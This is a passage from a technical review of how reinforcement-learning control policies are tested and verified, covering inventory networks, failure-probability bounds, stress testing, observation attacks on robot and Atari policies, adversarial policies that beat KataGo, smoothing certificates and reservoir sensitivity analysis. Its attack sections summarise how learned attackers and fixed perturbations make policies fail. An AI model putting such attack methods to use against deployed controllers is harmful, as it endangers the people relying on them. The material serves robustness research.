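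In *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023) used a differentiable simulator to train networks on 16 of Zipkin's problems, running each of 12 hyperparameter combinations once per problem. All 192 runs came within 0.25% of the optimal cost, the smallest gap they could detect because Zipkin had rounded his costs to two decimals. Networks can therefore represent a good policy, so the earlier gaps came from the training method. However, Alvo and colleagues trained a new network for every problem, with 32,768 simulated demand sequences, and tested it on the same problem.

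### Variation between training runs

Dynamic programming returns the same optimal values each time it solves a given problem. Reinforcement learning starts from random weights and usually samples its data at random, so each random seed and choice of hyperparameters produces a different network.

In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that manages inventory for Tmall, Alibaba's online shopping platform. They call sensitivity to hyperparameters a dealbreaker for companies. PPO and DDPG, a method that learns Q and adjusts the policy to increase it, each have at least ten hyperparameters that may need tuning. A combination that works on one dataset may fail on another, and even with the hyperparameters fixed, the result depends on the random seed. Testing a single combination for DDPG on Alibaba's data took about 24 hours.

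The synthetic experiments tested 50 combinations, reran the best five with five seeds each, and chose the winner by median result. Procedures like this are sensible, but the reported gap is for a selected network, and an ordinary training run may do worse. Alvo and colleagues likewise reported the best of three runs for problems with several locations, because some runs ended with poor policies.

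### Building classical rules into the network

*DeepStock* reduces this sensitivity by having the network output a target level instead of an order:

order = max(target − total stock, 0)

Total stock includes orders on their way. Xie and colleagues tested this base-stock form with three training methods in three settings. The table gives the cost above the optimum, without and with the base-stock form. For correlated demand, Xie and colleagues could only approximate the optimum.

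| Training method | Independent demand, 10 training sequences | Correlated demand, 10 sequences | Correlated demand, 5 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 8.9% → 7.9% | 12.7% → 7.5% | 15.1% → 8.3% |
| PPO | 5.0% → 3.4% | 19.4% → 10.7% | 16.8% → 10.9% |
| Differentiable simulator | 44.6% → 26.4% | 7.1% → 6.6% | 9.5% → 9.7% |

The base-stock form helped in eight of nine cases. It also reduced the search for good hyperparameters. With independent demand, it cut the number of combinations PPO needed to overtake the differentiable simulator from 32 to 7.

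The differentiable simulator did far worse here than in the two studies that found it nearly optimal. Those studies used tens of thousands of demand sequences for training, and Xie and colleagues found that the method tends to overfit when trained on only a few. A near-zero optimality gap is therefore evidence about a particular combination of method, data and problem.

On Alibaba's own data, the study combined the base-stock form with a second one that scales orders by past and forecast demand. After ten combinations of hyperparameters had been tried, the share of days on which products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher for DDPG without either form than for DDPG with both, and stock took 6.1 days longer to sell. In April 2025, Alibaba introduced the constrained policy for all imported products and 87% of domestic ones. Compared with a simulation of the previous policies,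 stock sold one day faster for imported products and two days faster for domestic ones, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. By October 2025, the policy covered more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Nobody can compute the optimum at this scale, so the policy can only be compared with other policies.

Even with the base-stock form, the network need not follow the base-stock rule, because its target can depend on the current stock. The paper notes that the network could in principle learn to undo the formula. Maggiar and colleagues instead penalized the network during training whenever an order responded to stock in a way that contradicts theory. The penalty changed average reward by no more than 0.26% for any delivery time. But it applies only in states the policy visits during training, so the network may still break the rule elsewhere.

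A stricter design, in which the network outputs the target stock level and cannot observe the current stock, guarantees that its orders follow the base-stock rule in every state. Maggiar and colleagues report that this design improves performance in the simple shop, but they warn that it is fragile because a small change in the problem, such as a delivery delay, can make the base-stock rule suboptimal.

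### Was the policy retrained?

A learned policy is robust to demand variance if one trained network performs well under several levels of variance. A claim of robustness can also mean that the training method produced a good network for each level, which is not robustness of a policy.

Suppose demand in the example shop lies between 40 and 60, so the optimal level is 56. If demand later spreads out to between 0 and 100, with the same average, a shop that still orders up to 56 earns 145.6 a day, 9% below the optimum. A shop that retrains can learn to order up to 80, the new optimal level.

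The networks of Alvo and colleagues belong to the second case, as do those that Maggiar and colleagues trained for different delivery times. But in their main experiment, Maggiar and colleagues used a single network for all the products. They also tested it on groups of products with equal demand variability, apparently without retraining. The gap to the optimum was wider for groups with more variable demand, as one would expect when the network estimates demand from only 32 observations. Training had covered the same range of variability, so the test does not show how the network would perform on demand outside that range.

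*Learning to replenish* (Kaur and Prakash, 2026) reports that its algorithm "adaptively updates the inventory replenishment strategy under dynamic scenarios" in pharmaceutical supply chains, at lower cost than several benchmarks. This could describe either a fixed network that responds to recent demand or an algorithm that keeps changing the network. Only a fixed network would provide evidence about how a deployed policy behaves when demand changes.

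Verleijsdonk and colleagues trained one set of policies on the true wear parameters of each component, then ran them on estimates of those parameters, since an owner would have only estimates. These policies worked well when components were similar, but policies trained on the full probability distribution of the parameters generally did better when components differed widely.

Frequent retraining also complicates verification, because a proof or test result for the old network does not carry over to the new one. Alibaba aims to retrain its policy about every six weeks on the most recent 90 days of data. The company found that stock sold 20% faster in July and August 2025, a period that included retraining, than a year earlier. This is some evidence that the retraining process is stable, although the comparison does not control for other changes.

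### What a small average gap can hide

The performance difference lemma weights each state's loss by how often the policy visits it, so a gap of 0.41% could mean slightly wrong orders every day, or perfect orders except in one state that occurs once in 10,000 days and costs 41 days' profit each time. States that never occur in the test do not affect the measured gap.

Suppose a network in the example shop follows the base-stock rule exactly up to a stock of 80 but orders 60 items a day whenever the stock exceeds 200. In normal operation the stock never passes 80, so the gap is zero. If a delivery error leaves 1,000 items in the shop, the network keeps ordering 60 a day while customers buy an average of 50, so the stock keeps growing.

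Maggiar and colleagues observed a failure of this kind. They trained networks on half a year of sales from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, which included no Christmas, and tested them on about three years that included Christmases and the 2016 earthquake. For each sample size, they trained 200 networks on different random samples of products. With 1,000 products per sample, the median network earned 2,198 per period, but the average over all 200 was about −735,000 because a few lost enormous amounts. In one example, a surge in demand after the earthquake pushed the stock outside its usual range, and the network then placed ever larger orders.

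The penalty for breaking the structural rules made very poor results rarer but barely changed the median, which was 2,200. Its effect on the average is unclear because the averages printed for the penalised networks are identical to the medians for the unpenalised ones, probably because of a copying error. With 10,000 products, the unpenalised networks averaged 2,232, close to their median of 2,240, so more data also removed most of the extreme losses.

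The length of the test also matters. Alvo and colleagues first trained their networks for several shops on runs of 50 periods, but costs rose significantly in longer simulations, so they doubled the length of the training runs.

A small optimality gap also does not measure how the policy would perform under a changed model, because it is calculated for only one set of parameter values, unlike Tan and Hartman's ranges. In feedback control, even an exactly optimal controller can become unstable after a very small change in the system.

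## Testing by random simulation and by adversarial search

For most problems, nobody can compute an optimal policy to compare a neural policy with, but engineers can still test the neural policy in a simulator. They can draw the simulated conditions at random to estimate how often the policy fails, or use a search program to look for conditions that make it fail.

### What a run of successes proves

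Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of episodes. The probability that n independent episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, every p for which this probability is below 5%. The limit is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

A thousand episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the policy fails in at most 0.3% of episodes. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the same calculation, its car would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash to show that the crash rate is low enough.

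Even a fast simulator may not run enough random episodes to reveal a rare failure. Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand, and a typical trained policy fell about once every 110,000 episodes. A tester who ran 300,000 random episodes, more than training had used, would have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no falls.

The bound covers only the distribution the tester sampled. The shop's network that over-orders only at very high stock would pass a million simulated days of normal demand. Simulations of aircraft collision avoidance have likewise missed extreme cases. The bound also assumes that nobody chose the policy because it had no failures in testing. If a team tests 100 policies that each fail in 3% of episodes, about five will complete 100 episodes without a failure.

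### Making rare failures common

Suppose ten gusts push a drone sideways during a flight and its policy does not correct for them. Each gust moves the drone by a normally distributed distance with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 metre. The drone hits a wall if the gusts move it a net distance of more than 15 metres to the right, which happens about once in a million flights.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way for the policy to fail. A search program, often itself trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the gusts. It receives a large reward for a crash and a penalty for each gust, which is larger for less probable gusts. Here the penalty is proportional to the square of the gust, so the crash with the smallest total penalty uses ten gusts of just over 1.5 metres each. A single gust of 15 metres would incur ten times the penalty. An engineer can learn from the result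 what to fix, but not the probability of a crash.

Importance sampling estimates that probability. The tester draws gusts from a distribution in which crashes are common, then gives each crash a weight equal to its probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the new one. If the new distribution has a mean of 1.5 metres, about half of the flights crash, and a crash in which the gusts total x metres has weight

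exp(11.25 − 1.5x)

A crash that only just reaches the wall has a weight of 0.000013, and a flight that does not crash has a weight of zero. The average weight over all flights is an unbiased estimate of the true crash rate. About 540 flights are enough for a standard error of 10% of that rate, while ordinary simulation would need about 95 million.

This efficiency depends on having found all the important ways to fail. If there were a second wall 15 metres to the left, the true crash rate would double. The shifted gusts would almost never cause a crash into that wall, so the estimate would stay at one in a million and its calculated error would stay small.

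In the drone example, the total displacement shows how close each flight came to crashing, so a search program can use it to measure progress toward finding a crash. Uesato and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the tester learns only whether an episode ended in failure. They trained a second network to predict the probability of failure, f(x), from the starting conditions x. The final policy failed too rarely to provide training examples, so they used episodes from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. This method assumes that the earlier versions failed in situations similar to those in which the final policy fails.

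To find a failure, the method draws many starting conditions, which takes little compute, and runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk. The two test tasks used the humanoid and a simulated racing car that had to avoid walls. The table gives median results for five trained policies on each task.

| Task | Random episodes needed to find a failure | Episodes with the predictor | Reduction |
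|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

For the humanoid, the expected search time dropped from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. A simpler method, which retries every starting condition that caused a failure during training, needed a median of about 10,000 episodes. It can also miss failures altogether, because a policy may have learned to handle those starting conditions but still fail from others.

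To estimate the failure rate, the same study used the predictor for importance sampling. It sampled starting conditions in proportion to their usual probability times the square root of f(x), which minimizes the estimate's variance if the predictions are right. The square root appears because the outcome is still partly random after the starting conditions are fixed, so sampling only the riskiest ones would be inefficient. The method took 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000, to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence.

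These savings help when a team is choosing between policies. In one comparison of 50 humanoid policies from different points in training, 36 had no failures after 500,000 random test episodes, so random testing could not rank them. Selecting by the predictor's estimates gave a policy that failed less than a third as often as the one random testing would be expected to select.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the risk of some starting conditions, a limited sample will often underestimate the overall failure rate, as with the drone's second wall. They suggest running ordinary simulation alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The search also stays within the distribution of starting conditions used in training, so it finds rare failures only if the tester's model of the world includes them.

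### Statistical verification during training

Engineers usually retrain a policy after it fails a test. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) automates this loop for robots. The method starts with a small region of starting states around the target and trains a neural policy on scenarios from it. Each scenario is a starting state with a sequence of disturbances. The method then draws new scenarios at random and checks that the policy breaks no safety limit and earns a stated minimum return. If the policy fails any scenarios, the method adds them to the training set and resumes training. When the policy passes, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process until it cannot extend the region further in any direction.

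The training algorithm is an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights and moves towards those that improve the result. The checking step is a form of statistical model checking, which estimates the probability of a violation from independent simulated runs. The final guarantee is that, with 99% confidence, at most 1% of scenarios from the final region lead to a violation or a return below the minimum. A test with a fixed number of runs would need 459 runs with neither outcome to give the same guarantee, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01.

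This guarantee is much weaker than a proof that every trajectory is safe. A policy that crashed from one starting state in 200 would satisfy it. The guarantee also applies only to a limited number of steps and to the simulated disturbances. Repeated testing weakens it further. If a loop runs 20 tests, and each has a 1% chance of passing a policy that should fail, the chance that at least one such policy passes can be as high as 18%.

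Curcio and colleagues tested the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. For each robot, they started from a region where control theory proves that a linear controller is stable if a linear model of the robot is accurate. The final verified region was 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart and 224 times as large for the quadrotor. The cart's state has four dimensions and the quadrotor's has 12, so if these figures compare volumes, both regions became about 57% wider in each dimension on average.

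Policies trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning method, and by three safety-oriented variants all failed verification, although their average returns had levelled off. Even in the small starting region, they broke a safety limit in 2.6% to 13.7% of cart scenarios and 5.3% to 47.6% of quadrotor scenarios. The comparison gave the new method far more computing power, with 1,000 processor cores for about 2.5 hours on the cart and 14 hours on the quadrotor, while a baseline used one core for about 4 and 10 hours.

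The hardware tests compared the verified networks with the linear controller. On the real cart, without deliberate disturbances, the network trained with noise in its observations and actions settled within 58 to 85 steps, or less than two seconds, while the linear controller took at least 953 steps. On the real quadrotor, the noise-trained network followed the path most accurately, and the linear controller failed when a powerful fan blew on the drone.

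The paper also argues that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for deployment. Policies from the last stage of the process were more reliable than those from the first, and neither first-stage quadrotor policy completed its course in a more detailed simulator. But the later policies had also trained for longer, so the comparison does not show that region size caused the difference.

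Tests on real hardware are still uncommon. In *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed (2026) reviewed 49 studies published between 2013 and May 2025, and they list the lack of validation in real applications and the reliance on simple tasks among the main gaps.

### Choosing the worst observation

An adversarial search looks for the disturbance that does the most damage, however unlikely it is. The disturbances must be limited, because an attacker who could change the policy's inputs arbitrarily could make almost any policy fail. For attacks on observations, this limit is the perturbation budget ε. If the true state is s, the attacker may report any state in a set B(s), which usually contains every state whose measurements each differ from the true ones by at most ε.

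Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call a Markov decision process with such an attacker a state-adversarial MDP. The policy π chooses its action from the reported state ŝ, but the reward and the next state depend on the true state s. The worst-case value of a fixed policy satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum:

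V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average, over actions a drawn from π(· | ŝ), of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′)]

In a robust MDP, by contrast, nature changes the transition probabilities. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, point out that a false observation does no harm unless it changes the policy's decision, whereas altered dynamics change the next state directly.

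The equation also shows that finding the worst attack is a reinforcement learning problem. With the policy fixed, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The attacker's action is the state it reports to the policy, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward. The result is an ordinary MDP, which dynamic programming can solve if it is small. If it is large, the attacker can train a network by running the policy and observing what happens, without knowing the policy's weights.

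The attacker has to look ahead. Suppose it reports a worn machine as good. The owner then runs the machine and earns 4 instead of paying 8 for a replacement, and so is 12 better off in that period. An attacker that minimised only the immediate reward would never make this false report. But making it whenever the machine is worn has the same effect as a sensor that always reads "good", and the value of a good machine falls to 56.2.

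In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained attackers of this kind against PPO policies for four simulated walking robots. The table compares average returns under their attack, uniform random noise with the same budget, and the strongest earlier attack.

| Robot | Budget ε | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attack |
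|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the Ant policy's return by 7%. The earlier attack made it stop moving, and the learned attack made it walk in the wrong direction. Testing with random sensor noise would therefore have made this policy seem robust, even with errors as large as the attacker's.

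Policies without neural networks can also be fragile. The same study computed an optimal tabulated policy for a small grid with a target and several traps. An attacker that could shift the reported position by one square repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A policy that remembered its past observations avoided nearly all of the damage. The tabulated policy was optimal under the assumption that the sensor is accurate, and the Bellman inequalities give no guarantee when the sensor is wrong.

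The 2020 paper proves that the best policy under attack may have to choose its actions at random, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP. It also proves that there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, so the designer may have to accept a lower value in one state to get a higher value in another.

### When a policy seems to resist attack

The 2020 paper also bounds the damage an attack can do. It compares the policy's action probabilities at the true state and at each state the attacker may report, using the total variation distance, which is half the L1 distance. If the largest such distance is d, the attack lowers the value in any state by at most

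2 × [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × largest absolute reward × d

For the machine, this bound is 1,820d. The lie about a worn machine changes the owner's action completely, so d is 1 and the bound is 1,820. This is too loose to be useful, since the true loss is only 7.6 in W and 5.5 in G. But the formula suggests penalising the network during training when a small change in its input changes its actions.

In the 2021 experiments, PPO policies with this penalty were far more robust. Under the learned attack, the Ant policy's return was 2,511, compared with −872 for the ordinary policy. The penalty's effect on returns without an attack varied between robots. Ant's return fell from 5,687 to 4,292 and HalfCheetah's from 7,117 to 3,632, while Hopper's rose slightly.

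The same experiments also show why withstanding known attacks is weak evidence of robustness. The penalised Ant policy still earned 3,412 under the strongest earlier attack, but the learned attack lowered its return by another 900. The return under any attack is an upper limit on the policy's worst-case return, and a better attacker may lower that limit. The learned attacker is a network trained by reinforcement learning, so it may not have found the worst attack either.

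Zhang and colleagues (2021) also alternated between training the policy and training the attacker. (Training with perturbed inputs can also increase a controller's stability margin.) Their most robust version combined alternating training with the smoothness penalty and a network that remembers past observations. On HalfCheetah, it earned 6,157 without an attack and 4,806 under the worst of hundreds of attackers, so robustness did not require halving normal performance. To limit the role of luck, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness.

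### Directions that random noise misses

Geometry explains much of why random noise affects a policy less than an attack of the same size. Suppose a policy scores each action by a weighted sum of its d inputs and takes the action with the highest score. A perturbation in the direction of one action's weights changes that action's score as much as possible for its size. A random perturbation of the same size is almost at right angles to those weights and typically changes the score by only 1/√d as much, which is one hundredth as much with 10,000 inputs.

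Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, calls a direction highly sensitive if a small shift along it greatly lowers the return while a random shift of the same size does not. In experiments on networks that play Atari games from screen images, Korkmaz took one random frame, found the direction in which a small shift would most easily change the network's action, and added that shift to every frame of another episode.

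The table gives the drop in score as a fraction of the largest possible drop, which comes from taking the worst action at every step. The direction in the last column came from a different network playing a different game.

| Game | Random noise | Direction from the same game | Direction from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
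| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

An attacker therefore does not need to compute a new perturbation for each frame, or even to have seen the game. In JamesBond, computing a new perturbation for every frame did much less damage than the fixed one, a drop of 0.10. The fixed perturbation kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped the character from jumping far enough. The changing perturbations pushed it towards different actions, whose effects partly cancelled out. As with the machine's owner, combining the worst attacks on single decisions did not produce the worst attack on the whole run.

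Directions taken from ordinary networks also worked on networks trained with the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues. In RoadRunner, directions from the same game caused a drop of 0.40, and directions from CrazyClimber caused a drop of 0.55. Random noise caused a drop of 0.02. Korkmaz concludes that the games contain patterns that are useful for choosing actions but easy to disturb, and that networks learn these patterns whatever the training method.

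The evidence for shared directions is strong in some games and patchy in others. Each figure is an average over only 10 episodes. A second way of computing the directions gave less consistent results. In BankHeist, for example, a direction from another game did no more harm than noise. All the policies came from the same family of training methods, and the games run on the same emulator, so the results may not apply to a robot or an inventory system.

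### Opponents that defeat Go programs

In a two-player game, an attacker can use legal moves, without tampering with observations, to lead the other player into situations it handles badly. A policy trained to do this is called an adversarial policy.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It already plays better than any human when it searches 64 positions per move, but the paper reports that the attacker could beat it even when it searched 10 million. One of the authors, an expert player, learned the attacker's strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

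The attacker does not play Go well in general. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not recognise that the ring is in danger until too late to save it. Human players can learn to see the threat easily.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had used since December 2022, was to start a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack. The second was to alternate, for nine rounds, between training the program against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the program. The third was to replace the network's convolutional layers, which process the board in small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The table shows how new attackers fared against the first two defences.

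| Version of KataGo | Defence | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | none | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | attack positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | the same, for longer | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | the same, for longer | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | the same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | repeated training against attackers | 512 | 81% |
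| After nine rounds | repeated training against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, so a test with only that attacker would have suggested that the problem was solved. All the later attackers in the table used some form of the ring strategy, except the one that won 91% of its games at 512 visits. It induced KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, a mistake nobody had known about. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

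The nine rounds of training gave a similar result. Each new version of the program soon won more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against the attacker it had trained with. Yet the attacker that won 81% at 512 visits had never played any of the intermediate versions, and it was trained with less than 5% of the computation spent on the program. The program had learned to recognise particular rings instead of the general pattern. The vision transformer was also vulnerable to the ring attack, which rules out convolutional layers as the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play training, in which the program meets only opponents that share its blind spots.

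The defences had some effect. More search helped the defended programs, and at high visit counts the attackers won less often than the original attacker had against the undefended program. The May 2024 version, the latest tested, still lost more than half of its games at 65,536 visits. These results are for the network and search together. Most neural controllers act without search, so the comparable results for them are those at low visit counts, where the attackers did best.

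### Lower bounds from added noise

There can be a wide gap between the robustness that attacks suggest and the robustness that can be proved. One of the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 to play Pong kept its perfect score of 21 under every attack they tried, but their method could not prove that any of its actions would stay the same under attack. Closing the gap from below requires a lower bound on the return under any attack within the budget. One way to get such a bound is to smooth the policy by adding random noise to each observation before the network receives it.

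Suppose that the machine's sensor reads 0 when the machine is good and 1 when it is worn, and that the owner replaces the machine if the reading exceeds 0.5. An attacker who can lower the reading by 0.5 can prevent every replacement of a worn machine, which again lowers the value of a good machine to 56.2. Now suppose the owner adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each reading. Without an attack, the owner replaces a worn machine with probability 84% instead of 100%, and the value falls from 61.7 to 61.4. Under the attack, the probability falls to 50% and the value is 60.5, which is 4.3 higher than under the same attack without noise.

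For a network, nobody knows the threshold, but a general property of the normal distribution takes its place. If an action has probability q under noise with standard deviation σ, and an attacker shifts the observation by a distance of at most ε, the action still has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With q = 84% and ε = σ, this gives 50%, as for the machine. The formula holds for any network of any size, because it uses only the distribution of the noise.

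*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends this from one decision to a whole episode. It proves that the same formula holds when q is the probability that an episode succeeds and ε is replaced by B, the total size of the attack, defined as the square root of the sum of the squared shifts at every step. This holds even if the attacker chooses each shift after seeing everything that has happened so far. Applying the formula to the probability that the return exceeds each of several levels gives a lower bound on the expected return. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) also uses smoothing to certify both single actions and total reward. One of its methods works out which actions an attacker could induce in each state and follows all the trajectories that could result.

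Suppose a smoothed policy succeeds in 99% of episodes without an attack, and an attacker can shift each observation by one tenth of σ. Over 100 steps, B equals σ, and the policy is guaranteed to succeed in at least 91% of episodes. Over 1,000 steps, B is 3.2σ, and the guarantee falls to 20%. Doubling the noise would raise the guarantee to 77% if the success rate without an attack stayed at 99%, but only to 38% if the extra noise reduced that rate to 90%. Longer episodes therefore require more noise, which makes the task harder.

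The tester must still estimate q by simulation, so the guarantee has a confidence level and covers only the simulator's distribution of starting states and disturbances. Within that distribution, it covers every attack on the observations up to size B, including attacks not yet invented. It does not cover a heavier robot or a Go opponent's legal moves, because neither is a small change in what the policy observes.

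## Finding which inputs and parameters a policy depends on

Simulation and adversarial search can show that a policy fails, but an engineer who wants to fix it also needs to know which inputs its actions depend on. Several sensitivity analysis methods only require running the policy, so they work whether the policy is a table, a neural network or a set of written rules.

### Derivatives, Morris screening and Sobol indices

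Consider a dam whose policy sets the daily release u, in cubic metres per second, from three inputs:

u = 500 + 100s + 200fz

Here s is the amount of water stored and f is the forecast of river flow, both uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The season z is 1 in the flood season and −1 in the dry season, each half of the time. A high forecast makes the dam release more water in the flood season, to make room for the flood, and less in the dry season, because farmers downstream will need less from the reservoir.

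The simplest measure of sensitivity is the derivative, which an analyst can estimate by changing an input slightly and dividing the change in output by the change in input. At average storage and an average forecast in the flood season, the derivative is 100 for storage and 200 for the forecast. Switching the season doesn't change the output at that point, because f is zero, so an analyst who tested only that point would wrongly conclude that the season has no effect.

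Morris screening repeats the test across the whole range of inputs. As IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a textbook chapter, explains, it starts at a random point and changes each input once, one after another, by a fixed step Δ. Each change gives an elementary effect:

effect of input i = [u(x with xᵢ increased by Δ) − u(x)] / Δ

Morris screening usually repeats this from 4 to 10 starting points. The average absolute effect, μ*, measures an input's importance. The standard deviation of the effects, σ, is large if the effect varies with the starting point, either because the response is curved or because the input interacts with another. The method cannot tell these two causes apart.

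Sobol indices divide the variance of the output among the inputs. The first-order index is the share that would disappear, on average, if one learned the value of input i:

Sᵢ = Var(E[u | xᵢ]) / Var(u)

The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if one learned every input except i:

Tᵢ = E[Var(u | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(u)

The total index includes every interaction that involves the input. The table compares the three methods on the dam.

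| Input | Derivative at the average point | Morris μ* | Morris σ | First-order Sobol | Total Sobol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Forecast | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Season | 0 | 100 | 115 | 0 | 0.8 |

Knowing only the forecast does not change the expected release, because the forecast's effects in the two seasons cancel. Its first-order index is therefore zero, and the season's is also zero. The interaction between forecast and season accounts for 80% of the variance, and only the total indices include it.

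To estimate the indices, an analyst draws two independent groups of n random input sets and runs the policy on both. For each input, the analyst then copies that input's values from the second group into the first and runs the policy again. The total index is half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's variance. A similar calculation on the same runs gives the first-order index. For k inputs this takes n(k + 2) runs, and IMMM-SFA recommends an n of at least 1,000, increased until the indices stop changing.

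| Method | Runs for k inputs | Runs for 7 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Derivatives | k + 1 | 8 |
| Morris, 10 starting points | 10(k + 1) | 80 |
| Sobol, first-order and total, n = 1,000 | n(k + 2) | 9,000 |
| Sobol, with an index for each pair | n(2k + 2) | 16,000 |

9,000 runs take seconds if each is one query of a small network, but Morris screening may be the only practical choice if each is a long simulation.

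### Four reservoirs on the Red River

The most detailed application to control policies comes from water management. Hanoi lies in the delta of the Red River, where floods caused an estimated $130 million of damage a year in the early 2000s. Four large reservoirs upstream hold back floods, generate electricity and supply farms with water. *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules* (Quinn, Reed and colleagues, 2019) compared computed operating policies for these reservoirs with the Vietnamese government's guidelines.

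The computed policies have seven inputs: the storage in each reservoir, the forecast water level at Hanoi, and a sine and a cosine that encode the date. Reed (2018), in *Conflict, Coordination & Control*, gives the formula for the release from each reservoir:

u = Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−Σⱼ ((xⱼ − cᵢⱼ) / bᵢⱼ)²)

Each term is a smooth bump centred on one combination of inputs, c, with widths b and height w. A sum of enough bumps can approximate almost any smooth rule. An evolutionary algorithm chose the parameters by simulating many candidates, keeping those with the best trade-offs between flooding, electricity and water supply, and varying them to produce new ones. It returned a range of policies, from the best for flood protection to the best for hydropower.

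The government's guidelines are if-then rules. For example, in the dry season a reservoir releases nothing if it is below its target level and a fixed minimum otherwise. The computed policies outperformed the guidelines on every objective while using the same information. However, the guidelines do not cover the periods between seasons, so the researchers used releases from one of their own policies for those periods.

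To find out how each set of rules used its information, the researchers simulated 1,000 years and approximated the variance of each release on each day:

Var(u) ≈ Σₐ Σᵦ (∂u/∂xₐ)(∂u/∂xᵦ) Cov(xₐ, xᵦ)

Each input adds its squared derivative times its variance to the variance of the policy's output, and each pair of inputs adds a covariance term. Suppose a reservoir's release changes by 0.6 units per unit of its own storage and by 0.4 per unit of upstream storage. If both storages have a standard deviation of 10 and their correlation is 0.5, the contributions are 36 and 16, plus 24 for the covariance. The reservoir's own storage then accounts for 47% of the variance, upstream storage for 21%, and the covariance for 32%.

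The covariance terms, which Reed labels second-order effects, measure how the inputs vary together. They are zero if the inputs are uncorrelated, even if the inputs interact strongly in the policy, so they are not Sobol interactions. Reed Group's training guide, *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, accordingly calls the method local.

Computing the indices separately for each day partly compensates for this weakness. In the dam example, the season is fixed on any given day, so the forecast explains 80% of that day's variance in releases, even though its first-order index for the whole year would be zero.

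### Adaptation and coordination

Under the policy that was best for flood protection, Hoa Binh reservoir's own storage explained most of the variance in its releases during the flood season of wet years. Storage at Son La, the reservoir upstream, became important as the dry season approached, and the forecast for Hanoi became important as the floods returned. In dry years with little hydropower production, Son La's influence disappeared, except when the dry season was particularly dry.

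The best policy for hydropower relied on other information, adjusting releases mainly to the storage in the smaller reservoirs. It filled the largest reservoirs regardless of conditions. The forecast mattered more in dry years.

The guidelines adapted much less. For long periods, no input affected the release from Hoa Binh. When the release did vary, Hoa Binh's own storage explained almost all of the variation. Two other reservoirs, Tuyen Quang and Thac Ba, each responded only to their own storage. Under the hydropower policy, by contrast, all four reservoirs had very similar patterns of sensitivity, which Reed interprets as coordination.

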